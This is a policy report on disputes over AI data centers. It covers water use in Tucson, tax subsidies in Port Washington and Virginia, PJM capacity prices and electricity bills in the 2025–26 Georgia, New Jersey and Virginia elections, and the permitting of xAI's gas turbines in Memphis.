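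This local argument justified close scrutiny of the original plan, especially the years in which it would use drinking water, its possible expansion and its offsets. The argument does not show that the first phase would have caused a shortage, since 440 acre-feet is about a quarter of 1 percent of the supply the state recognized for Tucson in 2014. It is weaker still against the air-cooled design, which should use about 95 percent less water on site, although the well permits allow more than four times Beale's estimate. The No Desert Data Center Coalition still opposed Project Blue after the redesign, citing energy bills and the power of large technology companies as well as water.

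## Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Virginia's tax exemption: disputes over public subsidy

Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a small city on Lake Michigan where a developer is building a $15 billion data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In April 2026 residents voted to require public approval for large local subsidies like the one the campus had received, but the vote came too late to affect the campus. Virginia lawmakers argued that spring over a much larger subsidy, a sales-tax exemption that had saved data center companies $1.9 billion in one year. They kept the exemption and added a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

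### The Port Washington campus and its subsidy

The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program to build very large AI data centers with Oracle and other partners. The developer, Vantage Data Centers, bought more than 1,900 acres and plans to build on 672 of them, according to WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026).

In November 2025, Port Washington approved a tax incremental district, which uses the property taxes from a new development to pay some of the development's costs. *Port Washington residents approve referendum requiring TID vetting* (Duran, 2026) reports that the district will last 20 years and pay $175 million for infrastructure on the site. Other accounts put the subsidy at $458 million, including interest. The project is also exempt from state sales tax on construction, servers and electricity, according to Power 107's *Port Washington passes bill to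 give public say*.

### How tax-increment financing works

Suppose farmland worth $10 million becomes a data center worth $510 million, and the city, county and schools together tax property at 1.5 percent a year. While the district exists, they still collect tax on the original $10 million. The tax on the added $500 million, called the increment, goes toward the project's costs.

| | Before | While the district exists | After it closes |
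|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable value | $10 million | $510 million | $510 million |
| Property tax per year | $150,000 | $7.65 million | $7.65 million |
| Share for city, county and schools | $150,000 | $150,000 | $7.65 million |
| Share for project costs | None | $7.5 million | None |

If the costs are $75 million, the increment covers them in ten years. With interest at 5 percent, repayment would take about 14 years and total $107 million. A city can borrow the money at the start, or the developer can pay for the work and collect the increment as reimbursement, as Vantage will. The second arrangement leaves the developer with more of the risk that the site will be worth less than expected.

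The public's loss depends on whether the developer would have built there without the district. If it would have, local governments lose $7.5 million every year until the district closes. If it would have gone elsewhere, they give up very little, because the extra $7.5 million a year would never have existed.

### The referendum of April 2026

Great Lakes Neighbors United, a local group opposed to the project, collected more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance that would require voter approval of any new district above $10 million. Regional business groups sued to block the ordinance. City officials replied that they "largely agree" with the business groups but had no choice under Wisconsin's direct-legislation law, which lets residents petition to put an ordinance on the ballot, according to the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel's *Port Washington Passes TIF Referendum Proposed by Data Center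 Skeptics* (2026).

On April 7, voters approved the ordinance by 2,710 to 1,371. Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026) reported turnout of nearly 51 percent. In *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. The sponsors hoped that opponents elsewhere would copy it.

The vote did not change the subsidy that provoked it. Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) explains that the ordinance covers only future districts and that a judge could still strike it down. Crews had already been working on the site for months, according to TMJ4. A separate lawsuit challenging the existing district was pending that April.

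The ordinance also limits subsidies rather than data centers, so a developer that pays for its own roads and sewers can build without a referendum. Because the ordinance applies to every kind of large development, some people may have voted yes to gain more control over city finances in general. Still, a two-to-one margin at that turnout suggests that dislike of the deal extended well beyond a few activists.

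### Virginia's exemption and its rising cost

Since 2010, Virginia has exempted qualifying companies from the combined state and local sales tax of around 6 percent on servers, network equipment, chillers and backup generators. According to JLARC, a company normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The exemption expires in 2035, but companies that invest tens of billions of dollars can keep it until 2040 or 2050. By late 2024 only Amazon Web Services had qualified for the longer period.

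The exemption also covers replacement equipment, so the public gives up the tax again each time a company buys new servers, typically every five years. A company that buys $1 billion of servers saves about $60 million at a 6 percent rate. If it replaces them at the same price after five, ten and fifteen years, it saves $240 million in total, but most of the construction work happens only once. The savings grow if each new generation of AI chips costs more than the last. Some companies now keep their equipment longer, which partly offsets this.

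Lawmakers first expected Virginia's data center sales tax exemption to cost the state about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank that favors repeal. Companies' savings from it rose from $928 million in fiscal 2023 to $1.29 billion in 2024 and $1.94 billion in 2025. The last two figures are from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which relies on company-reported numbers that the state did not independently check.

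Other states have made similar mistakes. Texas lawmakers expected their exemption to cost at most $14 million in a two-year budget, but the state now projects more than $3 billion for 2028–29 (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). In *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a report for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) argue that the industry's rapid growth has made such forecasts unreliable. An exemption has no annual spending limit unless lawmakers add one, because anyone who qualifies can claim it.

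Virginia residents also cannot see which companies benefit from the exemption, because state law prohibits officials from publishing figures that would identify a company. Good Jobs First criticized this practice in a later report, according to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025). JLARC found that a few companies received most of the savings in fiscal 2023, while the median company saved $5.4 million.

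### What Virginia gets back in jobs and revenue

JLARC estimated in 2024 that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs in Virginia, just over 1 percent of the state's employment. Construction accounted for 59,000 of them, so the number will fall if companies stop building. The companies that reported to the state for fiscal 2025 had 9,395 direct employees. Exempted tax came to about $207,000 per employee in a single year, compared with an average salary of nearly $120,000 for the newest jobs. Also counting contractors and construction workers would lower the cost per job considerably.

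In November 2026 JLARC published new estimates of what the exemption returns. They are much lower than its figures from two years earlier.

| Return on each $1 million of exempted tax | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 84 | 29 |
| Addition to Virginia's economy | $10 million | $6 million |
| State tax revenue | $480,000 | $220,000 |

The new revenue figure comes from Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), and the jobs figure from RealRadio804's *JLARC: Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026). AI chips may account for part of the decline. Equipment made up about two-thirds of the industry's capital spending in 2024, and most of it came from outside Virginia. The more a company spends on chips relative to buildings, the more tax it avoids for each construction job it creates.

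JLARC's revenue estimate excludes local taxes, which are the main financial benefit of data centers. The tax department's report includes them and is much more favorable. It projects that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in exempted sales tax. But local governments would receive $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion, leaving the state with $1.7 billion, or about 53 cents for each dollar exempted.

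The exemption therefore benefits counties with data centers, partly at the expense of the rest of the state. In Loudoun County, data centers provide 40 percent of tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. Mecklenburg County used the money to build schools, and Henrico County set up an affordable housing fund. Other counties gain far less because they have cut their tax rates to attract the industry. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of computer equipment would yield from $400,000 to $10.8 million in tax revenue over five years, depending on the county.

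In Texas, too, data centers should generate $5.1 billion a year in local taxes by 2028 while keeping billions more in tax breaks, according to a study described in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026).

### The 2026 attempt to end the exemption

In February 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) reported that the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions. Democrats controlled both chambers, so the dispute was largely within one party.

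Senate leaders wanted the revenue for public services. House Democrats and Democratic Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that early repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could harm the state's business climate, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The contract argument had some basis, since companies sign an agreement with the state to receive the exemption. JLARC had warned that taking the extension away from Amazon could lead to a legal challenge.

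The stalemate delayed the whole state budget until June 22, eight days before the deadline to avoid a partial government shutdown. The compromise kept the exemption and imposed a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. WTOP (2026) reported that it passed the Senate 23 to 16 and the House 71 to 22. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) called the tax unprecedented.

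A 100-megawatt data center running constantly would pay about $9.6 million a year in electricity tax. Lawmakers expect the tax to raise $600 million a year, less than a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. The gap could widen because the tax grows only with power use, while the exemption also grows with the price of chips.

Senators promised to keep pursuing repeal (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). A state group was due by December 15 to recommend further ways to raise revenue from the industry.

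### Would the data centers have come anyway?

Supporters of incentives point out that at least 38 states offer them, according to *2026 tax preference review*, a study for Washington State's legislature (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026). A company that loses its exemption in Virginia can therefore find one elsewhere. In 2024, the only major American data center markets without an exemption were in California and northern New Jersey. Both were small given how close they are to large customers, though high land and power costs could also explain their small size.

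Supporters also argue that the exemption is fair. States generally do not charge sales tax on equipment that businesses use in production, so taxing servers would treat data centers worse than other capital-intensive industries. And data centers add to local tax revenue without bringing many new residents who need schools and roads.

Dwayne Yancey, founding editor of Cardinal News (2026), argued that Virginia could find out for certain whether companies would stay without the exemption only by ending it, which would be a costly mistake if they left. He cited JLARC's earlier estimate that each dollar exempted produced $6.10 in personal income, but that income goes to workers and business owners, so it does not replace the state's lost revenue.

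Critics reply that companies choose sites mainly for power, land and network connections, and take the tax break because states offer it. A state review in Georgia estimated that 70 percent of data center construction there would have happened without the exemption, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. It still found a net gain for Georgia's economy. In the Washington State study, companies saved $42.4 million over about three years and reported adding 53 permanent jobs, or $800,000 per job.

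Virginia's tax department assumes that only 10 percent of the investment would have come without the exemption. That figure is from a 2019 JLARC review, before the AI boom, although JLARC has since used a lower one. Much of the evidence for the 10 percent figure comes from the companies, which have an interest in calling the exemption essential.

Whether repeal would raise money depends on this assumption, according to the department's own numbers. With the exemption, the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 produce a net $2.1 billion for state and local governments over five years. Without it, those governments would collect the sales tax as well as the other taxes, for a total of $8.6 billion if all the investment still came. If only 10 percent came, they would collect about $0.9 billion, so repeal would lose money. At 25 percent they would roughly break even, and at Georgia's 70 percent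 they would collect $6 billion.

Georgia's estimate may not apply to Virginia, but a break-even point of 25 percent is low. Companies would find Northern Virginia's dense fiber network and existing cluster of data centers hard to replace. More than a quarter of the investment would probably have come without the exemption, in which case Virginia is overpaying.

Repeal would probably do little to slow frontier AI. The exemption was worth about 4 percent of what companies invested in data centers in Virginia in fiscal 2025. If one state ended its exemption, some projects would move to another state. New York is also considering repeal, but it is very unlikely that every state would end its exemption, and even then data centers would cost only slightly more to build and equip.

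Legislatures could instead keep the subsidy and attach conditions. About 90 percent of Virginia's data center industry, measured by power use, claims the exemption, and JLARC suggested requiring noise studies or cleaner generators in return. Lawmakers could in principle demand AI model safety commitments in the same way. But a company could refuse and pay the sales tax, so it would have little reason to accept conditions that cost more than the exemption saved it.

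## Electricity bills and the 2025 elections in Georgia, New Jersey and Virginia

In November 2025, Democrats who had campaigned on the cost of living won statewide elections in Georgia, New Jersey and Virginia. Electricity bills were an issue in all three. In Georgia they won two seats on the commission that sets power prices, and their party took control of it in elections a year later. New Jersey and Virginia elected governors five months after a ninefold rise in the price their regional grid pays to keep power plants available. Data centers caused much of that rise, but natural gas prices and power plant construction contributed more to the earlier increases in Georgia's bills.

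Rezoning land for a data center mostly concerns people who live nearby, but higher electricity prices also affect households far from any data center. This could turn local disputes into a statewide one.

### How Georgia sets electricity prices

Georgia Power has 2.3 million customers, and households in its territory generally cannot switch to another supplier. The five-member Georgia Public Service Commission therefore decides what the company can charge, and it also rules on the company's plans for new power plants. Axios' *2025 elections* (2025) explains that commissioners serve staggered six-year terms and that the whole state votes on every seat, although each member must live in a particular district.

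When Georgia Power builds a plant, investors and lenders put up the money and customers repay it over the plant's life, plus a return on the part they have not yet repaid. For a $1 billion plant expected to last 40 years, customers would repay $25 million a year. At 8 percent, the return would add $80 million in the first year, bringing that year's total to $105 million, or about $3.80 a month per customer if everyone paid the same amount. The return shrinks as customers repay the cost, but over 40 years they would still pay about $2.6 billion in total.

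These payments go into base rates, along with the cost of power lines and staff. Customers pay for fuel through a separate charge, which depends heavily on the price of natural gas. The commission also decides how to divide costs among households, businesses and very large users.

A new data center can lower other customers' bills, because its payments help cover costs that households would otherwise bear alone. It can also raise them. If Georgia Power builds the $1 billion plant for a data center that closes after ten years, $750 million of the cost will still be unpaid. Unless the contract requires the data center to pay that amount, the commission may have to charge it to everyone else.

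### The Georgia election of November 2025

Alicia Johnson, a health care consultant, beat Tim Echols, a commissioner since 2011. Peter Hubbard, a clean energy advocate, beat Fitz Johnson, whom the governor had appointed in 2021. Each Democrat won nearly 63 percent of the vote, according to *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (Amy, 2025). No Democrat had won a statewide election for state office in Georgia since 2006.

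The commission had approved six rate increases in about three years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In upset, Democrats win in PSC races* (2025) put the combined increase at an average of $43 a month per household. By the election, a typical household paid more than $175 a month. Amy attributes the increases to natural gas costs and construction projects, including two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, near Augusta.

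The Democrats and their allies ran ads telling voters that their "power bill is on the ballot". Hubbard accused the commissioners of "rubber-stamping" Georgia Power's plans. In a victory statement quoted by The Current, he said voters were tired of "subsidizing corporate interests at the expense of their families". Alicia Johnson spoke of a single mother choosing between groceries and her power bill. Neither statement mentioned data centers, although Hubbard's complaint about subsidizing corporations could easily include them.

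The Republicans pointed out that they had that July frozen base rates for three years. They also argued that their policies had helped attract car and battery factories, and that Democrats would raise bills with environmental mandates. They said the problem of data centers had already been solved. In its December newsletter, the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) told residents that its rules ensured data centers would cause "NO increases" in their bills.

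Environmental groups spent more than $3 million to elect the two Democrats, mainly because they wanted Georgia Power to burn less coal and gas. Voters who wanted cheaper energy supported the same candidates, but neither cleaner nor cheaper energy necessarily requires building fewer data centers.

### What the commission has done since

The new commissioners took office too late to vote on the largest decision. Georgia Power had asked to add 10,000 megawatts of supply in five years, mostly from gas plants, to serve data centers and other growth. The commission scheduled its vote for December 19, less than two weeks before Hubbard and Alicia Johnson took office, and approved the expansion (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). During the year's hearings, the commission's staff had disagreed with the company about how much electricity large new customers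 would use. If the company's forecast proves too high, Georgia will have plants it does not need, and someone will have to pay for them.

Republicans kept a three-to-two majority through 2026. The base-rate freeze remained in place, but it allowed separate charges for fuel or hurricane repairs. Georgia Power also lowered bills over the summer.

In August 2026 Georgia Power announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data center in Savannah. Sanders (2026) reports in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* that the site would need about 3,200 megawatts, roughly three times what the computing equipment draws at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Georgia Power said the deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month, but it would not explain the terms, and the public version of the contract is heavily redacted.

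The claim is possible. If all 2.3 million customers saved $15 a month, OpenAI would have to pay about $414 million a year more than it cost to serve, or about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 3,200-megawatt site running constantly. That margin would have to be larger if the site took years to reach full power or if the utility gave large businesses a bigger discount. Without knowing the contract price, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI will pay that much.

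Hubbard's first term lasted only one year because the state had reset its election calendar after a long voting rights lawsuit. In November 2026 he beat Fitz Johnson again and won a full six-year term. Another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open seat against Josh Tolbert, whom pro-industry groups had supported with more than $3 million. The two wins gave Democrats their first majority on the commission in more than 20 years.

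The new Democratic majority on Georgia's Public Service Commission has promised lower bills and more clean energy. However, 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) reported that one commissioner expected past decisions to be hard to reverse, particularly those on Plant Vogtle. Customers must keep paying for a finished plant whichever party controls the commission. The majority will have more influence over plants and data center contracts that still need approval.

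### How PJM's capacity market works

New Jersey and Virginia belong to PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM, which owns no power plants, runs markets in which suppliers buy electricity and a separate capacity market, in which it pays plants to be available during peak demand. A plant that runs only a few days a year may not cover its costs by selling electricity, so the capacity payment gives its owner a reason to keep it open.

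PJM first forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve large enough that a shortage should occur only once in ten years. Plant owners then offer capacity at prices they choose, within limits meant to stop them from exploiting a shortage. PJM credits each plant according to how reliably it can run when the grid is under most strain, so a 100-megawatt plant counts for less than 100 megawatts.

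PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has bought enough capacity, using a demand curve that lets it pay more when supply is short. Every accepted plant receives the same price, even if it offered to take less. Electricity suppliers share the cost according to how much power their customers use at peak times and recover it through bills.

A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose 100 plants of equal size each offer capacity at $30 and the next plant offers it at $270. If PJM needs 100 plants, it pays a total of $3,000. If it needs 101, every plant receives $270 and the total is $27,270. Demand has risen by 1 percent and the cost is about nine times as high. Normally the higher price would encourage companies to build more plants, which would bring it down again. Building them now takes so long that the price can stay high for years.

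*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, lists the recent auction prices. The last column shows the monthly cost for a household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak times and whose supplier pays the full auction price.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost for 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
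| 2025 | $269.92 | $24.60 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $30.00 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $30.40 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $29.70 |

Three kilowatts is 0.003 megawatts, so at $28.92 the household owes just under 9 cents a day, or about $2.60 a month. At $269.92 it owes 81 cents a day, or about $25 a month. These amounts cover only capacity. The household also pays for the electricity itself and for the lines that deliver it.

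The last three prices would have been higher without a cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. The cap does not add supply, however, and in the July 2026 auction PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard (PJM 2026).

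The effect on bills varies across the region. New Jersey had already been paying $53.31 rather than $28.92, because congested power lines limit how much electricity it can import. The example household's monthly cost there would have risen from $4.90 to about $25. State law also leaves New Jersey's customers fully exposed to PJM's prices, because the utilities that deliver their power buy it from other companies. In Virginia, Dominion's customers have some protection because the company owns many of the plants that serve them. When the auction price rises, Dominion pays more for capacity, but its plants also earn more.

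### What the new governors promised and did

New Jersey's average electricity bills rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Capacity prices alone could account for most of that, since a $20 increase is 17 percent of a $120 bill. Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. In Virginia, Democrat Abigail Spanberger campaigned on lowering energy costs and said data centers should pay their fair share. Bloomberg Law's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025) described both as running on affordability. Sherrill won by about 14 percentage points and Spanberger by about 15.

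Sherrill declared the emergency on taking office in January 2026 and directed the state regulator to offset rate increases with bill credits. A governor cannot freeze PJM's prices unilaterally, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees them. Bill credits can spare households an increase, but the money has to come from another source. New Jersey also passed a law in 2026 that, according to Lahvis and colleagues, will begin to assign data centers more of the costs and risks of serving them.

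The electricity tax in Virginia's first budget under Spanberger makes data centers pay more to the state, but it does not reduce what Dominion or PJM charges households. The governors of Virginia and New Jersey can also press PJM for changes. The governors of PJM's member states formed a group to do this together in September 2025, before either of the two took office.

### How much of the increase did data centers cause?

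The most direct evidence comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which reruns each capacity auction without data center demand and compares the result with the actual one. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the monitor attributed to data centers 38 percent of the $16.4 billion total in July 2026 and 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total across the last four auctions.

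Lahvis and colleagues give the monitor's results for the first three of those auctions. The results cover all large additions to demand, nearly all of which are data centers.

| Year beginning in June | Increase in auction cost due to large loads | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 174.3% | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 65.5% | 1.0% |

Without the price cap, the cost increases for 2026 and 2027 would have been about 280 percent. By the monitor's figures, large loads accounted for nearly two-thirds of the capacity price in force when New Jersey and Virginia voted. For the household in the example, that share is about $16 of the $25 a month.

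Some of the data centers in this calculation do not exist yet. PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, based partly on forecasts from utilities. Developers may propose the same project in several places or abandon it. For summer 2025, actual demand from large loads was 14 percent above the forecast in the Chicago area and 12 percent above it in Dominion's. It was 12 percent below the forecast in one New Jersey zone, and in three other zones the expected demand did not appear. In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that they feared billions in unnecessary costs.

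The monitor's percentages also depend on what it holds constant. It removes data centers but keeps the shortage of new power plants. Gas plants have typically waited 7.4 years between applying to connect to PJM's grid and getting an agreement, and the main manufacturers of gas turbines have long backlogs. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that auction's shortfall to both data centers and supply-chain problems. If companies could have built plants quickly, the same data centers would have raised prices much less. Someone who reran the auction with plentiful new plants could attribute a large share of the increase to the plant shortage, and that share and the data centers' share might add up to more than 100 percent.

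PJM's own rules also contributed. Before the auction for 2025, PJM changed how it measures reliability and gave existing plants less credit, which reduced the supply on offer. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data to the industry, but its criticism may still be right and is consistent with the monitor's findings. A faulty model could make each new data center more expensive for everyone else.

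Capacity is also only part of wholesale electricity costs, which are only part of a household's bill. Total wholesale costs in PJM rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August, and data centers accounted for 9 percent of that total (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The auction totals overstate what customers pay because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts do not pay the full auction price.

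The monitor's evidence still supports the main complaint in PJM. Data centers were the largest new source of demand, supply could not keep up, and the price rose sharply. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. He says that under the current rules, technology companies cannot keep their promises to protect other customers.

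### Why growing demand can also lower prices

Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory, seems to contradict the complaint. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compares price changes in the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. The states with the largest increases typically had shrinking demand. Prices fell after adjusting for inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, as the American Public Power Association notes in its summary.

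The reason is that many of a utility's costs are fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each. A data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours. If the utility has capacity to spare, it spreads the same $1 billion over 11 billion kilowatt-hours and the price falls to 9.1 cents. If it has to spend an extra $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the price rises to 10.9 cents. The price stays the same if the extra cost is $100 million, which is 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center buys.

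For most of the 2010s, electricity demand was flat and many utilities had spare capacity, so they could serve new customers cheaply. Serving new customers costs more once a utility has to add capacity for them, especially when gas turbines and other equipment have become more expensive.

Wiser and colleagues tested demand alongside seven other factors, including natural gas, rooftop solar, power outages and state requirements for renewable energy. Their model accounted for most of the variation between states in the latest period, partly because it included a separate variable for California. Average prices there rose by 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice as much as in any other state, largely because of wildfires. Natural gas prices jumped in many states after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hurricanes and other storms added costs in some places. Utilities' investment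 in local power lines also rose by roughly half between 2019 and 2023, according to separate research cited in the paper.

These findings weaken any claim that data centers explain the national rise in electricity prices, which mostly kept pace with inflation over those five years. They are less informative about PJM in 2025, because the study period ends in 2024, before the $269.92 capacity price reached bills. The model compares only 48 states, so it can describe a broad pattern but may be wrong about any one state. It also uses the average price for all customers, which can fall while households pay more, for example if a data center negotiates a low rate.

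Wiser's 2025 presentation for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, is subtitled "It could go either way". *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by the laboratory and The Brattle Group, warns that the past may not be a guide to the future and gives PJM as the example. JLARC's 2024 forecast of higher household bills in Virginia is consistent with that warning.

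A data center's effect on bills therefore depends on where it connects, whether the grid has spare capacity and what its contract requires it to pay. In PJM, data centers have very probably raised bills already. Gas and nuclear construction better explain Georgia's increases up to 2025, but data centers could raise bills there later if Georgia Power builds 10,000 megawatts of capacity and the expected customers do not come.

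### Did data centers decide the elections?

Republicans in Georgia called their defeat a fluke. The commission races were the only statewide contests on the ballot in an odd-numbered year, and Atlanta and other Democratic cities elected mayors and councils the same day. About 1.5 million people voted, 30 percent of the number who voted in the 2024 presidential election.

At that level of turnout, the Democrats could have won 63 percent without persuading anyone to change sides. Georgia split almost evenly in 2024, so they would have won about that share if just under 40 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and just over 20 percent of Donald Trump's had voted again in 2025. City elections could account for some of the difference in turnout, since they gave Democrats another reason to vote.

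They do not explain everything, because the Democrats also won Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta that Trump had carried by 62 percent to 37. Many Republicans there must have stayed home or voted for a Democrat, and either would be consistent with anger over bills. Even some people with other suppliers were unhappy. Angela Ford of Stone Mountain, who gets her electricity from a cooperative, told the Associated Press that she had "heard a lot of bad things about Georgia Power".

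The elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia give a rough measure of the national swing, with both states moving toward the Democrats by about eight to ten percentage points from the 2024 presidential results. Georgia moved by about 27 points. Low turnout and the city elections must explain some of Georgia's extra swing, but electricity bills were the main subject of the campaign there and probably explain a good part of it.

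The effect of electricity bills is much harder to isolate in New Jersey and Virginia. A strong national year for Democrats could largely explain both governors' margins, and voters who cared about affordability were also thinking about rent, groceries and health care. New Jersey's bills had just jumped, yet the state swung no further toward Democrats than Virginia did. Two states are too few to prove anything, but the comparison gives no sign that capacity prices decided either race.

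Hubbard's second race was a better test of the fluke theory because it took place in a regular midterm election, with a Senate seat and the governorship on the ballot. He won again, so Democrats did not need an unusual election calendar to hold the seat. But they also swept Georgia's other statewide offices that night, so the result cannot show whether voters chose Hubbard for his views on electricity or because he was a Democrat.

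By 2026 data centers had become a larger part of the argument. Swartz reports that critics of the commission focused on Georgia Power's contracts with data centers, as well as on its gas plants and rising bills. Codi Norred, who leads a Georgia environmental group, said the result showed "how much people care about data centers and rising power bills". Norred treats the two as a single concern, and the election result cannot show how much each one mattered to voters. A resident may blame data centers for a bill that rose because of Plant Vogtle, or vote against the incumbents over the bill without having any opinion about data centers.

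The difference matters to AI companies because residents who object to a data center's noise or its effect on a battlefield usually want it to go elsewhere, while those who object to their bills may accept it if its operator pays enough. Georgia Power has presented the OpenAI deal as a way to make electricity cheaper. If the $15 saving is real, cancelling the deal would raise bills, and a commission elected to lower them would have a strong reason to let the project go ahead.

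Utility regulators still have more influence over frontier AI than most town councils. The Savannah site alone would use as much power as several of the largest data centers now running, and a commission can delay such a project by refusing to approve the power plants or contracts it depends on. So far, the winners in all three states have asked mainly for lower bills, cleaner energy and a fairer division of costs, not for changes to how companies develop AI models.

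## Memphis and Saline Township: opposition to sites built for frontier AI

Opponents in Memphis, Tennessee, and Saline Township, Michigan, fought sites built for leading AI developers. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a group of data centers, for its chatbot, Grok. xAI ran gas turbines there for about a year before it had a permit for any of them. The Saline Township site is The Barn, a $43 billion campus under construction. Oracle will run it for OpenAI as part of Stargate, the program behind the Port Washington campus. The township refused to rezone land for The Barn, but the developer sued and the township settled within about five weeks.

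### How xAI powered Colossus

Memphis's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, after local officials negotiated with xAI in private for months. The company moved into a former appliance factory in the southwest of the city. By its own account, it had 100,000 AI chips running within 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI generated electricity on site with gas turbines.

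The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the most detailed account of what followed, though the center represents the opponents in court. After residents noticed the turbines, the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the permits in August 2024, and the department had none. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines, but aerial photographs that April showed 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running.

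Generating its own power also meant that xAI had to deal with a county health department, rather than a utility regulator, for the decision about its turbines.

### The dispute over permits

The federal Clean Air Act normally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. The permitting agency estimates the emissions, decides what controls the equipment must have and takes public comments. A company that installs its turbines before it has a permit gets power months sooner, and the agency then has to rule on equipment that is already running.

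Shelby County reasoned that temporary turbines did not need permits, but opponents said the law contained no such exemption. The county approved the 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. By then xAI had removed the rest, after the NAACP gave formal notice in June that it intended to sue. The timing suggests that the threat prompted the removal, although xAI may have planned to remove temporary turbines anyway.

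The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's air pollution board. After a seven-hour hearing in December 2025, the board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide. Several members had serious concerns about the health department's decisions, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center.

### The part played by local Black-led groups

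In August 2024, ten months before the NAACP's notice, the Black-led groups Young, Gifted & Green and Memphis Community Against Pollution joined the Sierra Club in asking the county to investigate. The neighborhoods around Colossus already had a long history of industrial pollution. Hundreds of people attended the permit hearing in April 2025, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. When the county approved it, LaTricea Adams, who leads Young, Gifted & Green, said in a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) that "our community's health continues to be compromised for profit".

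These groups brought local knowledge and turnout, while the law center and Earthjustice, another environmental legal group, supplied lawyers. The campaign also won a commitment from the Memphis City Council, which voted in August 2025 to spend 25 percent of the tax revenue from xAI in the communities closest to the company's sites. The money compensates residents for living near the turbines, but it also gives them a financial interest in xAI staying.

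### Across the state line to Southaven

In March 2025 the chamber announced a second data center, Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven neighborhood near the Mississippi border. On July 16, the day the NAACP filed its appeal in Memphis, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site just across the border in Southaven. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but the turbines that power it are on the Mississippi site, outside Shelby County's authority.

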